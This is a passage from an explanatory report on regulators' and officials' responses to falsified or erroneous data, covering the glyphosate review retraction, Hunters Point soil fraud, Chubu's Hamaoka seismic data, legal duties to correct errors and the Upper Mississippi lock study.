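Regulators did much less when *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* withdrew a well-known paper on glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. The toxicologists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro had published it in 2000. They reviewed the existing evidence and concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. Regulators and other scientists cited the paper for the next 25 years.

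The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, wrote in the retraction notice that the authors had based their conclusion about cancer only on unpublished Monsanto studies and left out other long-term studies available at the time. Company emails released in lawsuits also suggested that Monsanto employees had written parts of the text without credit, and that the company might have paid the authors without readers knowing. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the paper had properly acknowledged Monsanto's involvement.

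EPA told reporters that it had never relied on the review article for its regulatory conclusions and had reviewed more than 6,000 studies on glyphosate. The retraction by itself changed no approval. EPA's response was defensible, because the retraction notice contained no finding that any experiment was fabricated, and a regulator with access to the original studies can assess them without the review. IBT had also tested Roundup, and some of those studies proved invalid, but Monsanto says it later repeated them all.

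Still, a review by apparently independent scientists can influence even officials who cite it only in passing. It may seem to corroborate the company's studies when it is largely a summary of them. An agency could check for this by removing the paper from its assessment and recording which conclusions then lose support. In effect, EPA has claimed that none would. Outsiders who doubt this have to find a conclusion that depended on the paper, although the agency could look for one far more easily.

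### Resampling the soil at Hunters Point

At the former Hunters Point naval shipyard in San Francisco, false data affected decisions about where people could live. The Navy had there cleaned ships contaminated by nuclear tests and run a radiation laboratory. It later hired Tetra Tech EC to find and remove radioactive soil so it could transfer the land to the city for housing and other development.

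In 2012, the Navy noticed that some soil samples did not resemble earlier ones from the same places. Tetra Tech concluded in 2014 that its workers had collected them elsewhere. One supervisor, Stephen Rolfe, later admitted in a plea agreement that he had told his crew about 20 times to fetch clean dirt from outside the survey area. He and another supervisor, Justin Hubbard, each received eight months in prison.

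Deciding how much of Tetra Tech's other work to trust was harder. The Navy's reviewers and the regulators examined the same records and reached very different conclusions, as EPA described in a December 2017 letter.

| Area | Soil survey units the Navy wanted to resample | Units EPA and state regulators considered unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel B | 15% | 90% |
| Parcel G | 49% | 97% |

The Navy was responsible for the cleanup and wanted to finish it, so it had a reason to prefer the smaller number. But reviewers can only detect falsification that leaves a trace in the records, and careful falsification may leave none. When one company supplied nearly all the data for a site, it makes more sense to ask which results someone can independently confirm than which look suspicious.

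In 2016, EPA and state officials told the Navy they would not support further land transfers until it resolved the problem. Retesting on Parcel G began in 2020. The Navy planned to dig up a third of the former trenches first, and the rest if it found contamination above the cleanup level. It could answer the original question by resampling because the soil was still there, though years of digging and refilling had made it harder to tell what the first crews had missed.

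The Navy had transferred Parcel A to the city in 2004, and people were living there. State health officials scanned its accessible ground in 2018 and found one radium-painted deck marker, buried near the homes. They removed it, and the residents stayed. A regulator can easily halt a transfer before it happens, but afterward it can do little except test the ground and, if necessary, move people out.

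### Hamaoka and the earthquake data

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands above the expected source of a major earthquake on Japan's Pacific coast. It has been shut since 2011, when the government asked the company to stop its reactors after the Fukushima disaster. Chubu applied to restart units 3 and 4, and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had to decide how strong an earthquake they must withstand. The NRA broadly accepted the company's figure of 1,200 gal (a unit of ground acceleration) in September 2023 and approved the corresponding tsunami height in October 2024, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

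Chubu employees chose the seismic wave they wanted and then picked 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The company had told the NRA that it simulated 20 sets of waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. Suppose honest simulations would give peaks averaging 100. Someone who wants 85 can select a wave with that peak and then keep running simulations until 19 more average about 85. Each wave is a genuine calculation and the falsehood is in the company's description of how it chose them, so an inspector who recomputed any of the waves would find nothing wrong.

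A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found misconduct in at least 208. It could not judge the other 17 because records were missing. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reported that the misconduct had begun by about 2012 and that managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) received a tip in February 2025 and began questioning Chubu in May. On 18 December the company told the NRA that its own inquiry had confirmed the misconduct, and on 5 January 2026 it told the public. Nine days later the NRA formally stopped the review. The NRA explained in its annual report (2026) that it could not assess an application whose documents it could not trust.

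It also froze most of Chubu's other pending applications for Hamaoka until it could confirm that the company had improved, but kept reviewing those that directly reduced risk. For new applications, it made exceptions for work needed to maintain safety functions, decommission the plant safely, protect it from attack or meet international commitments. A freeze without these exceptions could have made the plant more dangerous by delaying safety improvements.

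On 14 January 2026, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) ordered Chubu to report the facts by 31 March. The company also had to report the causes, any similar cases in the application and its corrective measures, each as soon as the findings were ready. Because Chubu had to search the rest of the application, the NRA did not have to find every false figure itself. But it was relying partly on a company that had just deceived it, so it also carried out its own inspections.

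The campaign group CNIC argued that the NRA should go further and reject the application immediately, as it had done with the Tsuruga plant. However, Tsuruga is not a clear precedent for rejecting an application over false data. The NRA paused that review over altered drilling records, but it rejected the reactor in November 2024 because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

Chubu announced on 14 September 2026 that it would withdraw both applications, so the NRA never had to decide whether to reject them. In November the industry ministry ordered the company to improve its operations (The Straits Times, *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*). Chubu submitted its improvement plan on 26 November and announced penalties for seven former executives (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). On 1 December,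 Zhang (2026), writing for Xinhua, cited Japanese media reports that the NRA's staff had rated the case at the most serious of four levels and that a penalty was expected before the end of the year.

Because of the false data, 31 residents who had been trying since 2011 to prevent the plant from operating did not get a court ruling on whether it was safe. On 27 October 2026, the Shizuoka District Court criticised Chubu for obtaining the NRA's assessment by deception, but dismissed their lawsuit because the reactors had almost no prospect of restarting. Jiji Press reported that the court ordered Chubu to pay half the costs even though the company had won. The residents' lawyer said the court had abandoned its role.

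### Weighing interruption against safety

People rely on approvals when they buy seed and farm equipment, settle on a medical treatment, or buy a home. If a regulator could cancel any approval whenever someone found an error, few would risk investing in anything that needed one. This is a strong reason to let an approval stand for people who relied on it in good faith, but a much weaker one for a company that obtained it with false data. However, a regulator often can't penalise the company without also hurting its customers.

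For a product already in use, the choice between leaving it on sale and suspending it can be put roughly as follows. Let p be the probability that the product is unsafe, H the yearly harm if it is, and B the yearly benefit that users would lose without it. Suspension is better if:

p × H > B

Suppose a pesticide has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, in which case it does $50 million of damage a year. The expected harm is $5 million a year. If farmers have no good alternative and would lose $8 million a year without it, the regulator should leave it on sale during the retest. If a substitute reduces their loss to $2 million, the regulator should suspend sales. So the decision depends on the available substitutes, even when the invalid study is the same. FDA's leniency towards medically important drugs follows this logic.

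The length of the retest multiplies both sides of the comparison equally, so it doesn't change which is larger. It does change the total loss, and the manufacturer has the most control over it. The manufacturer gains from every month of delay if its product stays on sale, but has a strong reason to finish quickly if the product is off the market. Fraud also makes p hard to estimate, because the study that should have provided the estimate is worthless. Using a low value because nobody has proved harm would reward whoever falsified the data.

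Hamaoka was an easier case because its reactors had not produced electricity for almost 15 years. Stopping the review did not reduce the electricity supply, though it postponed any benefit from a restart. Restarting the reactors on a false earthquake estimate could have led to a disaster. The NRA's response was therefore less severe in practice than it looked, and it does not show that the regulator would have shut down a running plant on the same evidence.

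### Who has to prove what

Regulators have four main options, which differ in what happens while the facts are uncertain and in who has to resolve the uncertainty.

| Response | Until the facts are clear | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the approval standing | Use continues | Critics or the agency must show that the approval was wrong |
| Leave it standing with a deadline | Use continues until the deadline | The holder must supply valid data in time |
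| Suspend the approval or review | Use or review stops | The agency must justify its distrust, then the holder must show that the data are valid |
| Revoke the approval | Use ends | The agency must prove a legal ground, and the holder must then apply again |

An agency can reasonably leave an approval in place if it can show that its conclusion holds without the false input. It should have to publish that analysis, because otherwise critics have to prove that the conclusion depended on the false input, and the records they need might be held only by the agency or the company.

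A deadline for correcting the data suits products that many people depend on and that show no sign of immediate danger. It works only if the approval is automatically suspended when the holder misses it. If the agency must first prove that the product is harmful, the holder has little reason to meet the deadline. The 30-day limit in the US nuclear cooling rule, by contrast, applies only to reporting an error.

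Suspension makes most sense before an approval takes effect, or when the holder itself falsified the data. The court did this at Westway, barring the agencies from funding or building the road until they had corrected their account of the fish. A company that unknowingly bought bad tests from a laboratory has a better claim to a deadline instead, though the public faces the same risk from its product.

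Revocation is the hardest remedy to obtain, and how hard depends largely on the legal ground. An agency that has to prove danger may be unable to act, because the false data have left it without evidence of that danger. If a material untruth is enough, as in US drug law, the agency has to prove only what the applicant said and what the records show.

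## What must an individual official do?

Most of the correction duties described so far bind agencies and companies. In *Marsh*, the Supreme Court explained when the Army Corps of Engineers must supplement an environmental impact statement, but not what a Corps biologist should do if his superiors refuse to supplement one. Most agency employees can't withdraw a figure or reopen a permit themselves, and can only report the error to someone with that authority. Their personal duties come from ethics codes, employment contracts, professional rules and criminal law. Criminal law mostly punishes false statements and active concealment, so an official who says nothing about someone else's false number often commits no offence.

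### US federal employees

The main ethics rule for the executive branch is section 2635.101(b)(11) of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations: "Employees shall disclose waste, fraud, abuse, and corruption to appropriate authorities." The word "shall" makes disclosure mandatory, but the rule does not mention errors. It covers a fabricated emissions reading as fraud, and arguably covers a misprint as abuse once a manager knowingly leaves it in a document that people rely on. The usual penalty for breaking the rule is discipline by the employee's own agency, which may itself want to keep the false number.

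Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a federal matter, or to use a document knowing that it contains one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An analyst who writes that a plant emits 10 tonnes of a gas, knowing that the figure is 15, could be guilty of this crime.

The statute also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require a specific legal duty to disclose that fact. David Safavian, a senior official at the agency that manages federal property, left out relevant facts when he asked for ethics advice about a golf trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. In 2008, the D.C. Circuit overturned his concealment convictions. The government had relied partly on general ethics principles for federal employees, and the court found that these did not specify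 which facts an employee must disclose. A second jury later convicted him of making false statements.

Suppose the analyst wrote "10 tonnes" in good faith and then saw the chimney test. She probably breaks section 1001 if she then certifies the assessment as accurate or gives an inspector the old figure, but probably not if she says nothing, even though the permit rests on the same false number.

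### The British codes

British civil servants have a more direct rule. Under a leaflet from the Civil Service (2010), they must set out the facts truthfully and "correct any errors as soon as possible". They must not deceive or knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or others. The duty to correct errors covers honest mistakes as well as fraud, and it doesn't exempt minor errors. The leaflet doesn't specify whose errors a civil servant must correct, but a civil servant who lets a minister rely on a colleague's figure they know is false risks breaking the rule against knowingly misleading ministers.

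The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* says the civil service code must require civil servants to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Special advisers, the political appointees who assist ministers, can be exempt from objectivity and impartiality but not from honesty. The code is part of a civil servant's contract, according to the Civil Service Commission's *The Civil Service Code*, so employers can enforce it through discipline. It does not cover everyone who produces official assessments. Environment Agency staff, for example, regulate much of England's pollution but are not civil servants.

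The Ministerial Code requires ministers to give Parliament accurate and truthful information, "correcting any inadvertent error at the earliest opportunity". The Prime Minister expects a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament to offer to resign. The duty to correct errors covers what ministers tell Parliament, so it applies to a false number in a department's assessment only once a minister has relied on that number in Parliament.

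### The Public Office (Accountability) Bill

A bill before Parliament, known as the Hillsborough Law, would add criminal penalties. It is named after the 1989 crush at a Sheffield stadium that killed 97 Liverpool football fans. An independent inquiry found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed supporters. The Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, and the Lords were expected to approve it within weeks (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*).

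The Lords gave the Public Office (Accountability) Bill its second reading on 1 September, according to Major's *Hillsborough Law update*. On 26 November, UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed it as a bill in the Lords, with a current text dated 21 October. It had not become law, so its duties did not yet bind anyone. The law firm Weightmans, in *Hillsborough Law*, expected Royal Assent in late 2026 or early 2027. The clauses described here are from the July text and may have been amended since.

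Clause 2 of the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, in its July text, expressly requires officials to correct any errors or omissions they find in information they have given to an inquiry or investigation. They must act quickly and "without favour to their own, or another person's, position". Someone who fails to comply, and intends to impede the inquiry or is reckless about doing so, could go to prison for up to two years.

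This duty applies only to dealings with investigations such as public inquiries and inquests. Officials who have relevant information must come forward without being asked, but the duty to provide and correct it begins only when the person leading the inquiry directs them to help. Suppose an engineer learns that a flood assessment overstates the height of a river wall. Clause 2 requires nothing of her while people are building houses behind the wall. If the river floods and people drown, she must notify the coroner and, once directed, disclose the true height. The government plans to extend the duty to serious health and safety investigations, among others, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*. Those investigations also usually begin after something has gone wrong.

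Two other parts of the bill could apply before the flood. One is clause 10, which requires public authorities to adopt codes of ethics. These codes must set an expectation of candour in everyday work, explain how staff can report breaches and state the disciplinary consequences. They would apply to many public employees who are not covered by the Civil Service Code.

Clause 12 makes it a crime for an official to mislead the public, intentionally or recklessly, through an act they know or ought to know is seriously improper. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) set a high threshold. The act must involve significant or repeated dishonesty on a matter of significant public concern, cause or risk harm, and depart significantly from proper conduct, and a reasonable person must consider it seriously improper. The notes give the example of a department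 covering up a policy's harmful consequences, and exclude accidental misstatements. The bill defines an "act" to include an omission, so an official who dishonestly leaves the false wall height on a public website might commit this offence.

Until the bill passes, prosecutors can use the common-law offence of misconduct in public office, which covers wilful neglect of duty serious enough to abuse the public's trust and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The bill would replace it with two narrower offences. One, with a maximum sentence of ten years, would cover officials who use or fail to use their powers to gain a benefit. Protecting an organisation's reputation would count as a benefit.

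### The prosecutor's duty

American prosecutors have the clearest official duty to correct a known falsehood. At Henry Napue's murder trial in Illinois, the main witness, George Hamer, testified that nobody had promised him anything for his evidence. The prosecutor had promised to recommend a shorter sentence for Hamer but did not correct him. In *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a state violates due process when it obtains a conviction with evidence it knows to be false. The rule applies even if the prosecutor did not ask for the lie but only left it uncorrected, and even if the lie concerns the witness's credibility rather than the defendant's guilt.

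The Court applied the rule again in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Justin Sneed had killed a motel owner and testified that Richard Glossip paid him to do it. He told the jury that he had received lithium in jail after asking for cold medicine and had never seen a psychiatrist. A jail psychiatrist had prescribed the lithium for bipolar disorder. The prosecutor's notes, which the defence received only in 2023, mentioned lithium and a doctor. Oklahoma's attorney general conceded the error, and the Court ordered a new trial. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the notes were too ambiguous to prove that the testimony was false or that the prosecutor knew it.

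Most elements of this duty have an equivalent in a risk assessment.

| Element | Prosecutor | Risk assessor |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Testimony the jury hears | An input the decision relies on |
| Knowledge | Knew or should have known, and a colleague's knowledge can count | The same test is possible, but knowledge may be spread across agencies and contractors |
| Failure to correct | Lets the testimony stand | Lets the input stand while the decision depends on it |
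| Materiality | Reasonable likelihood of affecting the verdict | Correction could change the conclusion or decision |
| Remedy | New trial | New assessment and a fresh decision |

The Supreme Court's treatment of the burden of proof in *Glossip* would also be useful. Once a defendant shows that the prosecution knowingly let false testimony stand, the state must in effect prove beyond reasonable doubt that the testimony did not contribute to the verdict. After *Seven County*, by contrast, opponents of a flawed environmental impact statement may have to show that the agency might have decided differently. The Court in *Glossip* also addressed the argument that the defence could have discovered the truth itself, which resembles the Westway agencies' argument that specialists could piece together the missing fish data. The Court answered that the duty to correct belongs to the state's representatives.

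The prosecutor's duty fits a junior analyst less well. A prosecutor hears the false answer in court and can correct it before the same jury, whereas an analyst may never meet the person who grants the permit. The official who presents the assessment to the decision-maker is the closest match to the prosecutor, and an analyst's equivalent duty would be to tell that official. The prosecutor's duty comes from a defendant's constitutional right to a fair trial. The plant's neighbours have no matching right to an accurate emissions figure, so a legislature or agency would have to create a similar duty for officials.

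The rule does little to punish individuals, even prosecutors. Courts enforce it by overturning the conviction, and in *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976) the Supreme Court gave prosecutors absolute immunity from damages claims over false testimony they use at trial. Bar authorities can discipline prosecutors, but their main incentive to follow the rule is the risk of losing the conviction.

### How to report a false input

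An official who finds a false input should first record what she found, when she found it, and how it differs from the published figure. In the Westway case, two Federal Highway Administration employees wrote memoranda about the same meeting, which helped the courts determine that the agency had known about the fish data since 20 August 1980. Keeping the record in the agency's own system is usually safer than taking it home, because US law has no general protection for copying documents, and an employee who takes confidential files home may give her employer a lawful reason to dismiss her.

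The next step is to tell whoever produced the figure, who may have an innocent explanation or be able to fix it the same day. Before 2012, this could leave a federal employee unprotected against retaliation. The Federal Circuit had ruled that employees did not make a protected disclosure when they told a wrongdoer about his own wrongdoing or reported misconduct as part of their job. Congress reversed both rulings in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012.

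If the author doesn't correct the figure, the official should write to the decision-maker and explain how the error affects the result. The official should be as specific as "the risk is 120 per million and the limit is 100," because a note that "the emissions figure may need revisiting" is easy to ignore. This step has little constitutional protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a Los Angeles prosecutor, Richard Ceballos, had written to his supervisors that a sheriff's affidavit supporting a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations, and he claimed that they punished him for it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that public employees speaking as part of their official duties do not speak as citizens under the First Amendment. Justice Stevens wrote in dissent that the ruling gave employees an incentive to speak publicly before talking to their superiors. Federal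 employees can rely on the whistleblower statute instead, while state and local employees depend on laws that vary by state.

Some agencies have a formal channel for dissent. At the NRC, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews before a senior manager issues a written decision. This makes someone answer the objection, but the agency is still judging its own work, and the disputed decision may take effect during the review.

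A federal employee can also go to an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress. The Office of Special Counsel investigates reprisals and can require an agency head to investigate and report on a credible disclosure. An Army Corps economist made such a disclosure in 2000 about a study of locks on the Upper Mississippi. The law doesn't require employees to try internal channels first, and an official who believes people are in immediate danger has good reason to skip them.

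Going to the press is the riskiest step. Federal whistleblower law can protect an official who does so if the information is neither classified nor specifically barred from disclosure by statute. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cancelling marshals' missions on overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The Transportation Security Administration fired him in 2006 for breaking its secrecy regulations. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a regulation could not remove his protection.

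British whistleblowing law gives employees a stronger reason to follow these steps in order. An employee who reasonably believes that a disclosure about danger, lawbreaking or a cover-up is in the public interest is most easily protected if she tells her employer. To be protected when telling a designated regulator, she needs a stronger belief that the allegation is true, and to be protected when going to the press, she usually needs a further justification, such as a well-founded fear of reprisal. She loses protection if disclosing the information is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

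### Where protection fails

US whistleblower law covers disclosures that an employee reasonably believes show a breach of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The 2012 Act added a provision on censored science, which it defines as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". To be covered by it, the employee must also reasonably believe that the censorship has caused or will cause one of the harms listed above. If a manager suppresses a test that would raise a plant's estimated risk from 80 to 120 per million, an employee can point to the breached limit. If the test would only raise the estimate from 40 to 60, her claim is much weaker, although the manager has behaved just as badly.

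An employee who suffers reprisal must show that the disclosure contributed to it. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This standard favours employees, but they need a working body to apply it. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides these appeals, lacked enough members to rule from January 2017 to March 2022, and again for several months in 2025. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

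In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career staff in posts that influence policy. The government estimated that it would cover about 50,000 positions. Agencies can dismiss these staff more easily, and the staff cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The whistleblower statute excludes policy-influencing posts, so the rule leaves agencies to protect these employees through their own procedures. A scientist in such a post who reports a false number would then depend on the agency she has contradicted. Supporters of the rule argue that elected leaders need to be able to remove staff who obstruct their policies. The President has to order each transfer into the category, so an official needs to know her current status before she decides where to report.

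### The problem of many hands

So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that each official is responsible for their own contribution unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them, and that negligent ignorance is a poor excuse. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole.

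For example, when FHWA refused to issue a new statement on Westway, each official involved left the question to someone else, and together they failed to make the judgment the law required.

A junior analyst has a duty to be accurate in her own work, report any false input she finds clearly and in writing, and refuse to repeat it. If the harm could be serious and her superiors ignore her, she should go further. She has no duty to sacrifice her career over an error that could not affect the decision. Federal law protects employees who refuse an order that would make them break a law, rule or regulation. The Ministry of Justice notes that, under the British bill, a junior employee's conduct is less likely to count as seriously improper if a manager directed it.

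A signatory has a greater duty, because other people treat the signature as evidence that someone has checked the document. Senior officials cannot repeat every measurement, so they can reasonably rely on competent staff until they receive a warning, such as EPA's letter to FHWA about the Westway fish data. After a warning, a signatory should ask the relevant expert directly and record the answer. During the British bill's committee stage, the minister Alex Davies-Jones said that an "act" could include approving other people's actions, according to Hansard's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2025). The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption has objected that the bill's misconduct offences lack a provision for senior officials who turn a blind eye, although its candour duty has one.

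A contractor owes its client an honest report, and a correction if the report turns out to be wrong. The harder case is when the client knows the truth and withholds it. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. For lesser harms, a contractor can object in writing and refuse to let the client publish an altered version under the contractor's name, though Lawler, the firm that sampled the fish at Westway, did neither.

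The law covers contractors unevenly. US law protects employees of federal contractors if they report serious wrongdoing to managers, inspectors general, contract officials or Congress, but not if they go to the press. The British candour duty would cover a firm with a direct contract with a public authority if its work had a significant impact on the public. It would not cover a laboratory hired by that firm unless the laboratory had its own health and safety responsibility.

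### Whether resigning is enough

Resignation ends an official's part in future decisions but leaves the false number in the assessment. It may even make correction less likely, since the agency loses someone who knew about the problem. Under the Civil Service Code, civil servants must resign if they have used the complaints procedure and still cannot carry out their instructions. That rule settles only whether they must obey. Their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave, so a former official may have less freedom to speak than she expected.

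Public resignation can draw attention to an error, but Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck found in *Resignation in Protest* (1975) that few senior American officials who resigned over policy said so openly. An official who stays because she thinks she can do more good from the inside has a reasonable excuse only while she is actually trying to get the number corrected. If she leaves, she should first at least report the error in writing to someone with the authority to act, and make sure her successor can find the evidence.

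## Why do known errors stay in place, and what gets them reported?

An official can report a false number to the right person, clearly and in writing, and still find it in the next draft. Her superiors may be committed to the project, depend on it for work, fear a lawsuit, or assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. Several of these pressures affected the Army Corps of Engineers' study of locks on the Upper Mississippi. They are unusually well documented because Army investigators read the internal emails and interviewed 38 witnesses. Researchers have also tested ways to get people to report more honestly, though mostly on auditors, scientists and doctors rather than officials.

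### The Upper Mississippi lock study

Barges carry Midwestern grain down the Mississippi to New Orleans for export. A modern towboat pushes about 15 barges in a group nearly 1,200 feet long, but most locks on the upper river are no longer than 600 feet. The crew has to split the group and take it through in two parts, which adds 45 minutes to an hour, and queues form in busy seasons. In 1988 the Corps began to study whether it should lengthen some of the locks. Congress funds such projects only if their benefits exceed their costs.

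Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist, managed the economic work from March 1993 to June 1998 and described what happened to it in a February 2000 affidavit, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 106-809*. His team had concluded that longer locks would not be worth their cost for the foreseeable future, and that only small federal measures or steps by the barge industry were justified. The Corps had planned to publish its recommendation in September 1998, but postponed it and put other people in charge of the economics. In July 1999 it told public workshops that a new analysis justified lengthening locks immediately. The plan covered seven locks and would cost about $1 billion.

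Sweeney alleged that senior officials had ordered four changes to the analysis. He said they told the economists to ignore most of the time savings possible if towboats helped each other through the locks, and to alter a term that measured how much shippers would pay to avoid congestion. They also had millions of dollars in repair savings from longer locks counted in the analysis, and told engineers to lower the estimated construction costs. He believed the benefits exceeded the costs only with all four changes.

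### How one exponent helped justify longer locks

The altered term was an exponent, N, in the formula the Corps used to forecast barge traffic. The formula appears in the National Research Council's *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001), a review that the Defense Department requested after Sweeney's disclosure:

Q = Q₀ × [(R − y) / (R − W₀)]^N

Q is the tonnage that shippers send by barge when the barge rate is y, and Q₀ is the tonnage they would send at the base-year rate, W₀. R is the rate for the next-best alternative, such as rail. As congestion pushes y up towards R, barge traffic falls to zero, and N determines how quickly it falls.

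Suppose rail costs $15 a ton and congestion raises the barge rate from $9 to $12. The fraction in brackets is then (15 − 12) / (15 − 9), or one half.

| N | Barge traffic remaining at $12 | Value of preventing the increase, per 100 tons of original traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 25% | $175 |
| 1.5 | 35% | $198 |
| 1.2 | 44% | $213 |

The last column is the area under the demand curve between $9 and $12, which is the most that shippers would pay to keep the old rate. When N is low, few shippers have a good alternative to the river, so more of them stay and relieving congestion is worth more. The real effect would be larger than in the table, because the traffic that stays also makes the queues longer. In this example, lowering N from 1.5 to 1.2 adds only 8 percent to the benefit, but that can be enough to justify a project that is close to breaking even.

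Corps economists originally argued from geometry that N should be 2. If the cost of trucking grain to a river port is proportional to distance, the port attracts grain from a circle of farms whose radius is proportional to R − y. The area of the circle, and so the tonnage, is proportional to the square of R − y. The National Research Council called this elegant but unrealistic. The circles around neighbouring ports overlap, which implies a lower N. Loading charges don't depend on distance, and farmers have different local buyers. Above all, the Corps had never checked any value of N against what shippers actually did.

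### What the investigators found

Colonel James Mudd, who commanded the Corps district responsible for the study, chose an N of 1.2 for grain in June 1999. He defended the choice in a statement to members of Congress, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2002). His economists had been using 1.5, which they took from the middle of a range suggested by an expert panel. Mudd thought that was a weak basis for such an important study, so he asked for a value calculated from a survey of Iowa grain shipments. But McLeod, a journalist, reported in the magazine Big River that Richard Manguno, Sweeney's successor, told Senate investigators Mudd had directed him to change the data to justify the expansion.

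The Army's inspector general largely agreed with Sweeney. Investigators reported in December 2000 that Mudd had personally ordered the change to make the project show positive net benefits, and that Corps leaders had known the alterations were mathematically flawed (CBS News, *Army Corps Engineered Numbers*). They also faulted two generals, Russell Fuhrman and Phillip Anderson, for creating a climate in which staff abandoned objectivity, but cleared six other officials and alleged no crimes. All three officers denied wrongdoing. The Army's vice chief of staff admonished Mudd but chose not to reprimand him, because he believed Mudd had considered his own method more reasonable.

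PEER, the campaign group that acted as Sweeney's legal representative, drew much of its *Response to the Testimony of James V. Mudd* (2001) from the inspector general's report. It quotes a passage in which Mudd recalled joking at a meeting on 5 May 1999 that the N that would justify large-scale construction was 1.25, a guess based on the many model results he had seen. A week later, economists and industry experts told him that they needed more research, and on 13 May he wrote to Anderson: "I've killed that idea." Mudd answered that nobody could have known the result in advance, since the economists had not yet added environmental costs to the model. Even so, an estimate is not neutral if the person making it knows roughly which value will produce an answer, cancels the research that might contradict it, and then picks a number just below that value.

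The mathematical flaw is a less convincing sign of bias. Mudd's figure was a weighted average of N for different parts of Iowa, and averaging exponents gives a different result from averaging traffic. If two areas of equal size have N values of 0.4 and 2.0, the average of 1.2 predicts that 44 percent of the traffic will remain in the example above. The areas would actually keep 76 and 25 percent, or about 50 percent overall. This error alone would have understated the benefits of longer locks. PEER's stronger objection is that the regional values were hypothetical, and that Mudd applied one year's data from one state to the whole river for 50 years.

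A National Research Council committee concluded in February 2001 that nobody should use the model's current results in the study, and it endorsed neither side's numbers. The model combined tonnages from 1991 with barge rates from a single day in 1994, and the Corps had spent nothing on measuring what shippers would pay. The committee was reviewing the Corps's work, not Sweeney's allegations, but it commented on the subject of each alleged change.

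| Change alleged by Sweeney | The National Research Council's view |
|---|---|
| Ignoring most of the help between towboats | The Corps should assess better traffic management before it calculates the benefits of longer locks |
| Lowering N | No value of N had adequate data behind it |
| Crediting longer locks with savings on repairs | The approach was sensible, but the Corps should recalculate with new traffic forecasts |
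| Lowering construction costs | The 25 percent allowance for unexpected costs was probably too low |

Mudd's supporters took the review as proof that Sweeney's model had been useless from the start. Sweeney did say in December 2000 that he would not rely on any of the proposed values of N and would prefer a different formula. But in August 1998 he and Manguno had recommended collecting better data on demand, which the committee also wanted. Manguno said in an affidavit that he could not conclude that 1.2 was outside the range of uncertainty, so that value was not demonstrably false. But it was an assertion without an adequate basis, and the Corps presented it to the public as the result of an analysis.

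Everyone also kept using traffic forecasts that had become outdated. A contractor had forecast that traffic through Locks 27, near St. Louis, would grow from 81.5 million tons in 1992 to about 92 million in 1999. It reached only 83.4 million, growing by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Sweeney acknowledged that his analysis had used these forecasts and that the Corps should normally have revised them once it had the real figures. The consultants later switched to Department of Agriculture projections, which the department had said were not forecasts, and the consultants extended them by 40 years.

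### Commitment to the project and dependence on it for work

Fuhrman, the Corps's second-in-command, had told staff that he was disappointed by the preliminary result and hoped that large-scale construction would prove justified. In October 1998 Mudd passed this message on to the economists in a memo. He told them to develop the case for near-term improvements and said that the country was better served by improvements that "err on the large-scale side". Economists who received the memo could tell, without an explicit order, which errors their superiors would tolerate.

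Psychologists have found that people become more committed to a failing decision when they made it themselves. For *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who had taken over someone else's choice, or whose division had done well, gave it around $9 million. The students had no careers or budgets at stake, so the result probably understates the pressure on someone who has defended a real project for years.

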